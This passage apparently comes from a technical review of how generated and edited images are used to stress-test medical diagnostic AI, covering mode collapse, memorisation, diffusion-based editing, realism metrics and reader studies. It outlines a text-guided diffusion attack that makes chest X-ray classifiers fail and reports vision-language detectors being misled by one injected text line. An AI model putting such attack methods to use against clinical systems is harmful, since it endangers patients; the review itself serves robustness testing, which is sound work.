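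The same loss could produce the same effect in a mammogram, though Chu and colleagues didn't study medical images. A diagnostic model might then respond to the hidden pattern instead of the visible tissue. A tester could check for this by slightly compressing both altered and real images and seeing whether the model's outputs change more for the altered ones.

Another useful control is to run images through a generator that doesn't change the disease, to see whether the processing itself affects the diagnostic model. The Pittsburgh study could have used its generators for this at the end of their first training stage, when they had only learned to copy their input.

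### Repeated lesions and copied patients

GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator makes only a few kinds of image because those are enough to fool the discriminator. Zhu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every input produces the same output. Mode collapse can make a test look much more precise than it is. Suppose a tester adds tumours to 1,000 scans and the diagnostic model finds 80% of them. The usual 95% margin of error would be about ±2.5 percentage points. But if the generator makes only five kinds of tumour, and the model always finds four of them and always misses the fifth, the effective sample size is five rather than 1,000.

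Milder losses of variety are easier to overlook. *Scaling Federated Learning Solutions with Kubernetes for Synthesizing Histopathology Images* (2025) reports no sign of mode collapse in its GAN for microscope images, but the generated images were much less diverse than the training images. The 11,323 samples used to train CT-GAN to add cancer were flipped, shifted and rotated copies of 169 nodules. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* points out that even images that look varied may not include more combinations of medical findings.

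A generator can also memorise its training images and reproduce them almost unchanged. This puts patients' privacy at risk. It can also inflate a diagnostic model's test score, because developers often use the same public datasets and the model may have trained on the images that the generator copied.

Diffusion models seem more likely than GANs to copy their training images. Akbar and colleagues trained both kinds of model on brain MRI and chest X-rays and measured the correlation between each generated image and every training image. The diffusion model copied more, especially when the training set was small. They suggest this is because a GAN's generator has no access to the training images and learns only from the discriminator's feedback, whereas a diffusion model learns by removing noise from the training images themselves.

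Copying is hard to measure because a generated image can resemble a training image by chance. *M3-Score* (2026) counts a generated image as suspiciously close if its distance to the nearest real image is smaller than the median distance from a real image to its nearest real neighbour. About half of the real images are that close to another by definition, so a perfect generator that copied nothing would score around 50%, and only a much higher rate would suggest copying.

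Comparing generated images with real images the generator has never seen avoids this problem. *CRAFT* (2026), which introduces a method for fine-tuning medical image generators, includes such a comparison. Its generated images were about as close to unseen test images as to the training images, whereas copies would have been much closer to the training images. A separate search for near-duplicates flagged 2 of 200 generated chest X-rays.

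## Images edited by diffusion models and text instructions

A CycleGAN learns one change, such as turning healthy images into cancerous ones, and must be retrained to make any other. A diffusion model trained on X-rays and their reports can make many changes because it follows written instructions. A tester can ask it to add fluid around the lungs, make a collapsed lung look normal or insert a pacemaker. Nearly all the experiments so far use chest X-rays, which hospitals have released in large numbers with their reports.

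### Adding noise and removing it again

To edit a scan, the program adds noise to it and has a network remove the noise under instruction. If $x_0$ is the original image and $n$ is random noise, the noisy image at stage $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,n$$

where $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise increases. The network estimates the noise as $\hat n$, which gives an estimate of the clean image:

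$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat n}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

A perfect noise estimate would return the original scan. Removing the noise in one step multiplies any error in the estimate $\hat n$ by $\sqrt{(1-a_t)/a_t}$, which is ⅓ at $a_t = 0.9$ and 3 at $a_t = 0.1$. More noise therefore allows larger changes to the scan, both requested and unrequested. Most editing methods remove the noise in dozens of small steps instead.

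The instruction enters through the noise estimate. The network makes one estimate with the prompt, $\hat n_c$, and one without it, $\hat n_\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat n = \hat n_\varnothing + w\,(\hat n_c - \hat n_\varnothing)$$

The guidance weight $w$ is usually well above 1, which makes the requested finding more likely to appear but often lowers image quality. A tester can also restrict the change with a mask, or steer the denoising with the score of a diagnostic model.

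Most of these editors compress the image into a smaller grid of numbers, edit that grid, and use a decoder to rebuild the pixels. The output therefore differs slightly from the original even when the instruction is to change nothing.

With a diffusion model, unlike a GAN, the tester can choose the finding, the region and the strength for each image without retraining. This takes more computing. AdvGAN alters an image in one pass, whereas the method in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) needs 150 noise estimates per image. That is rarely an obstacle for a test set, since some editors take under two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. A bigger problem is that the model learns which findings tend to occur together, so editing one often changes the others.

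### What else a prompt changes

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, built an editor from two existing models and used it to add eight findings, one at a time, to 100 normal chest X-rays. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 of the 800 edited images without knowing the prompts. They saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of images for six of the eight findings, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules. They judged 93% of the images realistic, though they saw no real X-rays for comparison.

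The readers also saw many enlarged hearts that the prompts had not specified. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes both. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other prompts.

Cooke and colleagues then tested four diagnostic models with the six more reliable prompts. Adding one finding also raised the models' scores for the others, and Cooke and colleagues concluded that the models use any sign of disease as a shortcut to every diagnosis. Some of the higher scores were correct because the images did show a second condition, so the team compared the scores with the readers' findings. But they compared each edited image with an untouched original, so they couldn't account for effects of the editing itself. Two models tended to report oedema whatever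 the prompt was, which could be caused by a shortcut or by a faint haze left by the editing. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that changes invisible to readers may have affected the test.

Steering edits with a classifier's score has the same weakness, because an edit can raise the score by changing correlated features. Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, edited 240 X-rays to show more fluid around the lungs and tracked a classifier's scores for 14 other findings. Penalising changes in those scores cut their median drift from 0.46 to 0.20, and the fluid score still rose almost as steadily. The same classifier steered the edits and measured the drift, so some of the improvement was guaranteed. The exact values are also doubtful, because drift is an average change in probability, which can't exceed 1, but the reported values go up to 1.55.

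### Protecting part of the image with masks

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used masks to separate findings that usually occur together. One of their examples is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and collapses it. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a diagnostic model can score well by detecting the drain instead. Testing for this requires X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax, and the real test set had only 16 of them. Editing with a prompt alone didn't help because it could remove the drain along with the pneumothorax.

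RadEdit produced 628 such images. Each went through the following steps, nearly all of which can introduce an unintended change:

1. The tester takes an X-ray with both findings and outlines the pneumothorax as the "edit" region and the drain as the "keep" region. If the first outline is too tight, part of the pneumothorax will survive.
2. The program reduces the X-ray to 512×512 pixels and compresses it. This can erase fine detail, such as the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung.
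3. It adds noise and stores the noisy versions, which later help to recover the patient's anatomy.
4. It removes the noise in steps. Inside the edit region it follows the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process" with a guidance weight of 15. The prompt describes a normal chest, so other diseases in that region may disappear as well.
5. Outside the edit region it removes the noise without a prompt. This avoids a visible seam, but it also allows unrelated anatomy to shift.
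6. After every step it restores the drain from the stored version. A second tube that nobody outlined has no such protection.
7. The decoder rebuilds all the pixels, including those of the drain, and may leave a faint texture of its own.
8. Another model checks whether the image changed in the way the description did, and the program discards poor matches. This filter can have biases too, and it may favour the most obvious edits.
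9. The tester labels the result "no pneumothorax" and counts a positive answer as an error. If some of the pneumothorax survived, the label is wrong and the diagnostic model may be right.

Pérez-García and colleagues ran a similar test with COVID-19. They trained a model on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so that it could learn to recognise the source instead of the disease. They removed the signs of COVID-19 from positive images and left the rest of each image unchanged. In both tests, they also tested a comparison model whose training data or methods made the shortcut less useful. The table shows accuracy in percent.

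| Test | Model | Real images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 removed | Shortcut likely | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19 removed | Comparison | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax removed | Shortcut likely | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax removed | Comparison | 93.7 | 81.7 |

The comparison models are meant to rule out editing artefacts as the cause, since artefacts should have reduced their performance too. This control works well for COVID-19. In the pneumothorax test, the comparison model lost 12 points, which Pérez-García and colleagues attribute to some remaining reliance on drains, but traces of pneumothorax left after editing would have the same effect. The control also assumes that both models react to artefacts in the same way. Still, the main finding is credible, because Rueckel and colleagues had already found the same weakness using real X-rays of patients with drains.

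Masks also help keep the reference outlines valid when the tested model outlines organs. Pérez-García and colleagues added oedema to healthy lungs and reused the original lung outlines as the reference. The comparison model's Dice overlap with those outlines fell from 95.5% to 80.1% with LANCE, a prompt-only method designed for everyday photographs, but only to 93.9% with RadEdit. Most of the loss with LANCE therefore came from lung borders that moved during editing, not from the model's difficulty with oedema.

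RadEdit was the most precise editor until Afaq and Raza built one with a final step that copies the original pixels back wherever the mask forbids changes. Two readers who didn't know which method had produced each image judged 93.3% of 240 edits from the new editor valid, compared with 82.1% for RadEdit, and saw unintended changes in 1.7%, compared with 7.1% for RadEdit. Afaq and Raza ran RadEdit themselves, so its developers might have got better results from it. But copying the pixels back clearly helps, because without that step, unintended changes in their full set of 2,400 edits rose from 0.8% to 4.1%.

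### Searching for a prompt that fools the model

RadEdit tests a suspicion that someone already has. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, instead let an optimiser search for edits that make a classifier fail:

1. Start with the prompt "chest X-ray image of *t* pathology", where *t* is an invented word with no fixed meaning.
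2. Compress a real X-ray, add noise, and remove it under this prompt with the image generator Stable Diffusion.
3. Give the result to the classifier and calculate how far its answer is from the desired wrong one.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the network that turns the prompt into numbers, leaving the generator and the classifier fixed.
5. Repeat, and among the versions that fool the classifier, keep the one closest to the original.

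The attack requires white-box access. Although it is text-guided, the optimised prompt is a list of numbers, so people can't read it to find out what changed in the image.

Pal and colleagues tested three network designs on atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and on 15 labels at once. The table shows AUROCs.

| Task | Network | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Text-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
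| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 15 labels | DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 15 labels | ResNet | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 15 labels | EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The text-guided attack did the most damage in every row, but the pixel attacks were surprisingly weak. PGD barely affected two of the atelectasis models, whereas it defeated the MRI model tested by Joel and colleagues with changes of about one grey level. The FGSM images were also visibly noisy, with an SSIM of only 0.52 to the originals, although a change of one grey level hardly lowers SSIM. A well-tuned PGD attack would probably have done more damage with less visible change, so the table doesn't establish that text-guided attacks are stronger.

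Pal and colleagues checked plausibility by measuring image similarity and asking a clinician whether the diagnosis had changed. The text-guided images had an SSIM of 0.91, the highest of any attack they tried. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the multi-disease images. Pal and colleagues call this an initial assessment that more radiologists should repeat. The assessment also needs a baseline, because clinicians sometimes change their minds when they see the same X-ray twice.

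Pal and colleagues conclude that regulatory evaluations that test only with pixel attacks may underestimate clinically relevant weaknesses. They recommend adding generative attacks, especially for products that directly influence diagnosis, prioritisation or treatment, and checking whether the AI's answer changed while the clinical content stayed the same. That check seems essential, because without it a tester would have counted up to a quarter of the multi-disease images as failures when the diagnosis may really have changed.

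### Rewriting the report

*CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) generates chest X-rays from altered radiology reports to imitate human errors, such as missing a finding or mistaking it for another. A program checks the original report for 17 clinical concepts, such as "nodule" or "enlarged heart", and records each as present or absent. It changes some of these entries, then deletes or inserts sentences in the report to match. A version of Stable Diffusion adapted to chest X-rays generates a new image from the altered report. It does not use the original scan, so the result is not an edited image of the same patient.

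Rafferty and colleagues made 14,360 images from 3,590 test X-rays and tested seven networks on them. The networks got 47.3% wrong when the images swapped one sign of a disease for another sign of the same disease, and 88.2% wrong when the images added a second disease. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that models can withstand ordinary attacks and still be vulnerable to clinically meaningful ones.

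The scoring rule explains much of the higher figure. For an image with an added disease, a network had to rank the original and added labels as its top two out of six. Random guessing would fail 93% of the time. "Healthy" was one of the six labels, and more than half of the added-disease images came from healthy patients. For those images, the network had to rank both "healthy" and a disease at the top, even though the two labels contradict each other.

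The lower figure is easier to interpret, but it still includes every image in which the generator failed to draw what the report described. Rafferty and colleagues report no check by radiologists and no results for images generated from unaltered reports. The networks' average AUROC on the generated images was only 0.52 to 0.55, so the images may have contained little usable evidence of the labels. CoRPA's concept list could still help researchers decide which edits to try on a real scan.

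### Editing with a general-purpose image model

In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana, a general-purpose Google model that generates and edits images. A tester using such a model can describe the change in words and doesn't need a medical image generator.

The first test was whether a pneumonia classifier relied on side markers and other lettering. Nano Banana removed these from 200 chest X-rays, half of them with pneumonia, and the AUROC barely changed, from 0.965 to 0.967. This is evidence that the classifier did not rely on this particular shortcut.

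They then added a small calcified granuloma, usually a harmless scar from an old infection, to the 100 normal X-rays and left the pneumonia images unchanged. The AUROC fell to 0.957, and the classifier's average probability for "normal" fell from 0.754 to 0.721. Peng and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards false alarms. But an X-ray with a granuloma isn't entirely normal, and they had excluded real X-rays labelled "not normal" but without lung opacity from their data, so a slightly lower score for "normal" may be reasonable.

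Only the normal images went through the editor in this test, so any artefact it left could also have lowered the AUROC. The marker test doesn't rule this out, because both groups went through the editor in that test, and an artefact that shifted every score equally would have left the AUROC unchanged. Editing the normal X-rays without adding a granuloma would have separated the effect of the editor from that of the granuloma.

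Peng and colleagues tested the eye-disease model VisionFM, which distinguishes 39 categories in photographs of the retina, by adding shadows and tessellation, a pattern in which the deeper blood vessels show through. Shadows lowered the AUROC only from 0.994 to 0.992, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when a disease is rare, fell from 0.928 to 0.888. Mild tessellation had little effect. Moderate tessellation lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.996 to 0.822 for central serous chorioretinopathy (fluid under the retina) and from 0.983 to 0.857 for bleeding in front of the retina. It did not affect the probability for two kinds of blocked retinal vein.

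An expert gave the tessellated images an average plausibility score of 4.56 out of 5 and the shadowed ones 3.90. The expert reviewed 45 tessellated images covering seven diseases, or about six per disease. If VisionFM's test set was similarly small, one badly misread eye could explain the whole drop to 0.822. The expert rated only plausibility, not whether the original disease was still visible. In *Med-Banana* (2025), trained annotators separately scored whether an edit followed the instruction and whether the anatomy remained consistent.

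General-purpose editors can leave their own marks on images. Every image that Nano Banana generated from scratch had a digital watermark, and some had unusual borders. When Peng and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on generated X-rays, cropping those X-rays first raised its AUROC on one set of real X-rays from 0.643 to 0.792. Networks are sensitive to such marks, so a tester should look for them in edited images too.

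### Do generative attacks find failures that pixel attacks miss?

RadEdit provides the best evidence that edited images can reveal why a diagnostic model fails, although it doesn't search for a model's weak points. Its edits showed that a pneumothorax classifier relied on chest drains. A pixel attack would almost certainly have fooled the classifier too, but it wouldn't have revealed this reliance. A hospital can act on that information, for instance by not using the software on patients who already have a drain.

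The attack by Pal and colleagues is less informative, partly because nobody knows what the optimised prompt changed. The clinician's readings partly answer the objection that the edits altered the diagnosis. If every image the clinician saw had fooled the classifier, the clinician and the AI really disagreed on nearly all of the atelectasis failures and about three-quarters of the multi-disease ones.

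Artefacts are harder to rule out. Adding noise to an X-ray, removing it and rebuilding the pixels can destroy subtle signs of disease, which by itself would push the AUROC towards 0.5. Most of the text-guided results are between 0.44 and 0.56, so lost detail could explain much of the drop in performance. But for atelectasis the AUROCs were 0.39 and 0.40, meaning the classifiers ranked healthy patients above sick ones more often than not. Lost detail can't explain that, so the search must have found changes that misled the classifiers.

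Those changes could still be an invisible pattern like those PGD computes, produced by a different generator. JPEG compression can remove fine patterns, but it raised EfficientNet's multi-disease AUROC only from 0.44 to 0.46 on these images and from 0.50 to 0.53 on PGD's. Because compression did little in either case, the small gain here is weak evidence that the changes to the image are broader.

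A sham edit, a control that the Pittsburgh study also lacked, would help to separate the effect of the search from that of the editor. It would use the same generator and amount of noise but a prompt that requests no change. An AUROC near 0.8 would mean that the search caused the damage, and one near 0.5 that the editor did. Testing a diagnostic model that has already withstood strong pixel attacks, such as AutoAttack, would also show whether generative attacks expose anything new. Pal and colleagues came closest to this when they retrained EfficientNet with 75% adversarial images. Its AUROC was then 0.54 under the text-guided attack and 0.60 under PGD, so it hadn't become robust to either.

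## What makes a generated medical image realistic

Researchers often call a generated image "realistic" without saying in what respect. The word has at least four meanings, and an image can be realistic in one sense but not another.

| Kind of realism | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | An expert can't tell the image from a patient's | A faint checkerboard pattern gives away an X-ray that shows an obvious fracture |
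| Statistical | A set of images varies in the same ways as patient images | A set contains 1,000 copies of one genuine mammogram |
| Anatomical | A human body could look like this | A collarbone stops halfway to the shoulder |
| Diagnostic | The image contains the evidence for its label | A generator smooths away the tiny calcium deposits in a mammogram labelled "cancer" |

A set of 1,000 copies of one mammogram can look real, show plausible anatomy and match its diagnosis, but it has no variety. A mammogram missing the calcium deposits that its diagnosis depends on looks like any healthy breast and would pass every check except one for the diagnosis. Testers most need diagnostic realism, meaning that the image shows the condition it is labelled with, because without it a model that reads the image correctly gets marked wrong.

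Many studies measure little of what makes a generated medical image realistic. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies that generated medical images. Of these, 101 reported an automated quality measure and 50 had people look at the images, so at least nine did neither.

### Asking radiologists to spot the fakes

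The largest recent reader study of visual realism, published in *Radiology* (Tordjman et al., 2026), tested 17 radiologists on 264 X-rays, half of them generated. In the first phase, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and diagnosed them, without knowing that OpenAI's GPT-4o had made 77 of them. Seven of the 17 (41%) noticed that the set included AI-generated images. With so few readers, the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 64%. The radiologists also had a small hint, since the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Alarming New Study* (2026).

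The radiologists then learned what the study was about and sorted the same kind of images into real and generated. They were right 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On 110 chest X-rays, half of them from the diffusion model RoentGen, they were right 70% of the time. The difference between the two sets could be due to chance. Individual accuracy on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92% and had no correlation with years of experience, although specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. (The press release also gives a range of 62% to 78% for the RoentGen set, but the paper's abstract gives those two numbers as the confidence interval of the average.)

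The 41% is the share of radiologists who noticed any fakes, while the 75% is the share of images they sorted correctly. Together, these figures suggest that many of the images had visible flaws that radiologists tend to overlook while making a diagnosis.

The same study also measured diagnostic accuracy, which matters more for testing diagnostic AI. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both the generated and the real X-rays. So images that experts could often recognise as fake still showed the intended finding clearly enough to diagnose. But they may have been textbook cases, and equal accuracy on easy images is weak evidence about subtle disease.

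Results from other reader studies vary widely. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a headline figure close to Tordjman's, from a separate experiment with a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. *MAM-E* generated mammograms with a diffusion model, and a radiologist with 30 years' experience did no better than chance at identifying them (AUROC 0.49), but the test involved only one reader and a small set of images. In the 2021 Pittsburgh study, five radiologists spotted between 29% and 71% of altered mammograms before training.

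Part of this variation comes from how researchers display the images. *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* (2022) shrank its mammograms to at most 532 pixels high before showing them to three breast specialists, to hide the CycleGAN's checkerboard pattern and lack of sharpness. This was reasonable because the researchers wanted to know whether the anatomy looked plausible. But a diagnostic model usually receives the image at a higher resolution, artefacts included, and the specialists' verdict doesn't apply to that version.

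### Asking software to spot the fakes

In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested how well 17 vision-language models, which accept both images and text, detect generated images. They took 1,200 real images (500 chest X-rays, 500 skin photographs and 200 X-rays of children) and had Google's Nano Banana edit each one to show a different diagnosis. A second Google model and then a clinician rejected edits that looked implausible.

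Given only the image, most models correctly identified real images, but many did so because they labelled nearly every image real. Two versions of InternVL-3.5 detected just 32% and 10% of the edited skin photographs. Adding the patient's age, sex and diagnosis as text lowered these rates to 10% and 1%.

Chiu and colleagues then left the images unchanged and added one line to the text record. When the line said that Nano Banana had edited the image, accuracy on real images fell by an average of 61 percentage points. The accuracy of MedGemma-27B, a medical model, fell from 97.6% to zero on real chest X-rays. The same line raised the share of edited images that the models detected by about 60 percentage points. Instructing the models to ignore the line hardly helped. With that instruction, MedGemma-27B correctly identified between 2% and 28% of the real images it had got wrong because of the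 line, depending on the dataset.

A verdict that depends on a record saying the image is edited doesn't assess the image itself, even though such records are normally true and reasonable to rely on. A tester who screens generated images with one of these models should therefore give it only the pixels. Even then, an image may pass only because the detector is weak.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

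The best-known automated measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It measures statistical realism, as follows:

1. Feed every patient image and every generated image to Inception, a network trained on everyday photographs, and record 2,048 numbers (features) from one of its last layers.
2. For each of the two sets, calculate the average of the features, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which describes how much each feature varies and which ones vary together.
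3. Treat both sets as bell-shaped distributions and calculate the distance between them:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_p - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_p + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_p\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscript $p$ stands for patients and $g$ for generated images, and Tr means the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. Lower is better, and zero means that the averages and covariances are identical. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

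$$\text{FID} = (\mu_p - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_p - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. This short version is enough to show why a good score says little about a diagnosis.

Suppose the feature is −1 in half of the patients and +1 in the other half, because there are two types of breast. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A generator whose images have feature values that follow a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation gets a perfect FID of zero, but most of the breasts in those images fall between the two types and resemble no patient.

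Rare failures also barely change the FID. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the generator garbles 1% of its images, shifting the feature by 3 in those images. The FID rises by about 0.003, whereas the same shift in every image would raise it by 9, more than 3,000 times as much. In a test set of 10,000 images, the 100 garbled ones could still change a diagnostic model's measured error rate by up to one percentage point.

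Small lesions also tend to disappear before FID is calculated, because the software normally resizes images to 299×299 pixels. A mammogram 4,096 pixels high shrinks about 14-fold, so a calcium deposit seven pixels wide ends up half a pixel wide. A lesion that remains visible affects FID only if it changes features that Inception learned from photographs of things like dogs and furniture.

FID has no natural pass mark. It depends on the number of images, and the FID between two sets of real images isn't exactly zero. The sensible baseline is therefore the FID between two separate sets of patient images.

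### What StyleGAN2 learned and what it missed

To test which statistics a GAN learns, researchers need to know the true statistics of its training images. In *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks*, Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues (2022) therefore trained StyleGAN2, one of the best GANs of the time, on simulated images whose properties they could control. They used mammogram-like textures, ultrasound speckle (the grain in an ultrasound image) and slices through digital breast models from the FDA's VICTRE software. They trained each GAN on at least 100,000 images and compared 10,000 of its images with 10,000 simulated ones.

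The generated images looked realistic. They also had realistic grey-level distributions and autocorrelation, which measures how similar pixels are at a given distance from each other. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) settled at a low value for most of the sets.

The GANs did worse when the training set contained more than one kind of image. Kelkar and colleagues blurred half of the textures to imitate images from two hospitals with different equipment. The GAN didn't reproduce the coarseness and complexity of the blurry half, but its FID was about as good as when all the textures were sharp. When the training set was an even mix of two kinds of speckle, the GAN made too many images that fell between the two, as in the bell-curve example. When one kind made up only 5% of the training images, the GAN failed to reproduce it.

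The breast slices came in four types with different ratios of fat to glandular tissue. This ratio matters because cancer is both more likely and harder to see in dense breasts, which have more glandular tissue. The GAN left out some types, got others wrong, and drew some ligaments as broken. Although its slices had a good FID, they would have misrepresented the patients in a test comparing an AI's accuracy in fatty and dense breasts.

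A statistic chosen for its medical relevance can also fail to reveal a missing group if the tester reduces it to one number. Kelkar and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the speckle set with the missing 5% had one of the best values. The divergence can be scaled to run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. On that scale, a generator that reproduces 95% of patients perfectly and omits a completely distinct 5% gets an excellent score of 0.025, even though it would be useless for testing an AI on the patients it left out.

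The study tested a single GAN design from 2020 on simulated images, so newer diffusion models may not fail in the same ways. It also didn't measure how well a diagnostic model performed on the generated images. But FID's blind spots come from its formula, so a better generator wouldn't remove them.

### Anatomy that could not exist

Generated images can also have a low FID and still show misshapen body parts. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of generated mammograms. One came from a diffusion model trained on images of Swedish patients, and the other came from StyleGAN2 trained on images of Vietnamese patients. Their FIDs were 22 and 43, within the range of 10 to 50 that other researchers report for such images. Some of the breasts had sharp corners or breaks in their outline,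 and both sets contained too many large breasts.

Deshpande and colleagues, who work at the FDA, built a program to find the misshapen ones:

1. Trace the outline of the breast, leaving out the straight edges of the picture.
2. Measure how sharply the outline turns at each point.
3. Divide the outline into 64 stretches, add up the turning in each, and count how many stretches turn a little, a lot and so on. A nipple causes one sharp turn, so several sharp turns are suspicious.
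4. Do this for real patients and train an isolation forest on the results. This algorithm splits the data at random until each image stands alone. Unusual images need fewer splits.
5. Run the generated images through the forest and rank them from most to least unusual.

The paper measures how well the program concentrates artefacts in the most unusual 1% of images, and reports AUROCs of 0.97 for the diffusion set and 0.91 for the StyleGAN2 set. Three imaging scientists then looked for artefacts. They flagged about two-thirds of the images in that 1%, which was 1.5 to 2 times the rate among the least unusual images. This means they also flagged between a third and just under half of the least unusual images. Either the readers were too suspicious, or many of those images had flaws that don't affect the breast's outline, which the program misses because it ignores everything inside the breast,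 including any tumour.

In CT, the organs in generated scans can be compared with those in real ones. *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (2025) used FID to measure visual quality and a separate program to outline the organs in both sets of scans. The average correlation between real and generated scans was 0.91 for organ volumes and 0.96 for organ positions. Correlation can miss consistent size errors, because it would still be 1 if every generated organ were exactly 20% too big.

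A statistical test can also flag a very small difference. *Simultaneous Dual-View Mammogram Synthesis Using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) generated both standard views of a breast at once. A non-expert judged the two views anatomically consistent in 94% of 500 pairs. Measures of overlap between the outlines in the two views differed from those of 2,500 real pairs ($p < 10^{-19}$), but the averages differed by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With thousands of images, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the difference is more useful than the p-value.

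### The 7Cs and the ScoreCard toolkit

Because no single measure covers all of this, FDA researchers have proposed seven criteria for synthetic medical data, known as the 7Cs. In *Beyond Fidelity* (November 2026), Kahaki, Webber and colleagues released ScoreCard, free software that applies the criteria. The paper doesn't represent an official FDA position.

| Criterion | What ScoreCard reports |
|---|---|
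| Congruence | How closely the features of generated and patient images match |
| Coverage | How much of the variety in patient images the generated set reproduces |
| Constraint | How many images break anatomical or other rules |
| Completeness | How much of the expected accompanying information is present |
| Consistency | Whether completeness is the same across groups of patients |
| Comprehension | Whether the documentation explains how someone made the data and what it is for |
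| Compliance | Nothing; the provider is responsible for following laws and policies |

For the constraint criterion, the tester writes down $K$ rules, such as a limit on the shape of a cell, and checks all $N$ generated images. Let $I(s_i, c_k)$ be 1 if image $s_i$ breaks rule $c_k$, and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint violation rate is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k I(s_i, c_k)$$

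The maximum is 1 if the image breaks any rule, no matter how many, so the formula gives the share of images with at least one violation. Adding rules can raise this rate but never lower it. If ten independent rules each have a 3% violation rate, the CVR is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. Two CVRs are therefore comparable only if they use the same rules.

In practice, the software counts how often a feature falls outside the range found in patients. This is easy to automate, but it doesn't reliably show whether an image breaks a rule of anatomy, because an unusual patient may fall outside the range and an impossible image may have ordinary brightness and texture. The result also depends on the number of patient images. If the range runs from the lowest to the highest of $n$ values, images from a perfect generator will still fall outside it $2/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 12% for 16 images.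 Kahaki and colleagues used 16 microscope images as their reference and found violation rates of roughly 1% to 5% for individual features. The rates were probably this low because the generator worked from the outlines of cells in the same 16 images.

One simple way to measure coverage is to compress each image's features into two numbers, plot every image as a point, and draw the smallest convex polygon around the patient images and another around the generated ones. The score is the area the polygons share divided by the total area they cover. A few extreme images can stretch a polygon, so a generator could score well and still leave the middle of the plot almost empty.

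Kahaki and colleagues tried ScoreCard on three kinds of image. In the table, higher cosine similarity and overlap are better, as are lower Jensen–Shannon values. The software used different features for each kind of image, so scores can be compared only between images of the same kind.

| Generated images | Cosine similarity | Jensen–Shannon | Polygon overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope slides, coarsely trained diffusion model | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
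| Microscope slides, fine-tuned diffusion model | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Mammograms, StyleGAN2 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Mammograms, diffusion model | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Head CT with contrast agent, simulated | 0.03 | 0.96 | Low |

The mammograms are from the same two collections Deshpande and colleagues examined, and were compared with patient images from the United States. The diffusion model did better on every measure, but it was trained on mammograms of Swedish women and StyleGAN2 on mammograms of Vietnamese women. The type of generator, the women's anatomy and the hospitals' machines could all have contributed to the gap. The diffusion model also has the better FID, 22 against 43. Each FID presumably compares a set with its own training images, so the difference in population probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Scoring the real Swedish and Vietnamese mammograms against the American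 ones would show how much of the gap is unrelated to the generators.

Deshpande and colleagues found misshapen breasts in both sets, so even the better-scoring one combines good statistical realism with uneven anatomical realism.

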